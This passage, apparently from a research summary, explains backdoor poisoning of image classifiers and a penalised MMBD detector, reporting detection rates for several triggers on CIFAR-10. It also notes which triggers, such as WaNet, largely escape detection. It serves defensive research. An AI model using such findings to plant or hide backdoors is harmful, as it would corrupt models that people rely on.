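For a given strength and alignment, a trigger is easier to learn when it shifts features in a direction in which clean features vary little. Such a shift also leaves the poisoned pictures far from the clean ones relative to the normal spread. The result is *latent separability* in an encoder's features, where pictures labelled as the target class split into a clean cluster and a poisoned one, while every other class forms a single cluster. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) suggests that the split occurs because the network learns a separate shortcut rule for the poisoned pictures. A defender who has the training data can search each class for such a split.

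Yang and colleagues use the same separation when the defender has only the trained model and a few clean images. An existing detector, MMBD, searches for the input that the model assigns to a given class by the widest possible margin, and flags a possible backdoor if one class's margin is unusually wide. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to this search for inputs that resemble the class's genuine features. The penalty removes most of what could produce a wide margin for an ordinary class, but the trigger can still produce one for a backdoor's target class.

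With one source class on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the detection rate for the BadNets patch from 66% to 96% and the share of clean models correctly cleared from 86% to 96%. Detection was lower for the two triggers with high overlap, rising from 10% to 48% for IAD and from 0% to 36% for Bpp, as one would expect if the method relies on separation. But the method detected WaNet in only 20% of trials, even though its overlap at the deepest layer was low.

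The poisoning rate also affects detection. With all classes as sources and a 10% poisoning rate, the method detected 88% to 100% of the attacks with WaNet, IAD, Bpp and label-consistent triggers. At the lower rates used in the main experiments, it detected 36% to 88%.

A backdoor can succeed without clearly separated features. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an attack with reduced latent separation had a success rate of 90.56%. The penalised detector still found it in 98% of trials, so weaker clustering doesn't hide a backdoor from every method.

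Another experiment tested triggers that resembled the target class, using parts of a dog's face with "dog" as the target. As the face became more prominent, its overlap with real dog features rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 that dog pictures had with each other. Attack success rose from 88.33% to 100%, while detection fell only from 100% to 90%. This experiment can't isolate the effect of overlap on success, because a more prominent face is also a stronger trigger. That would require varying the overlap while keeping the trigger equally visible.
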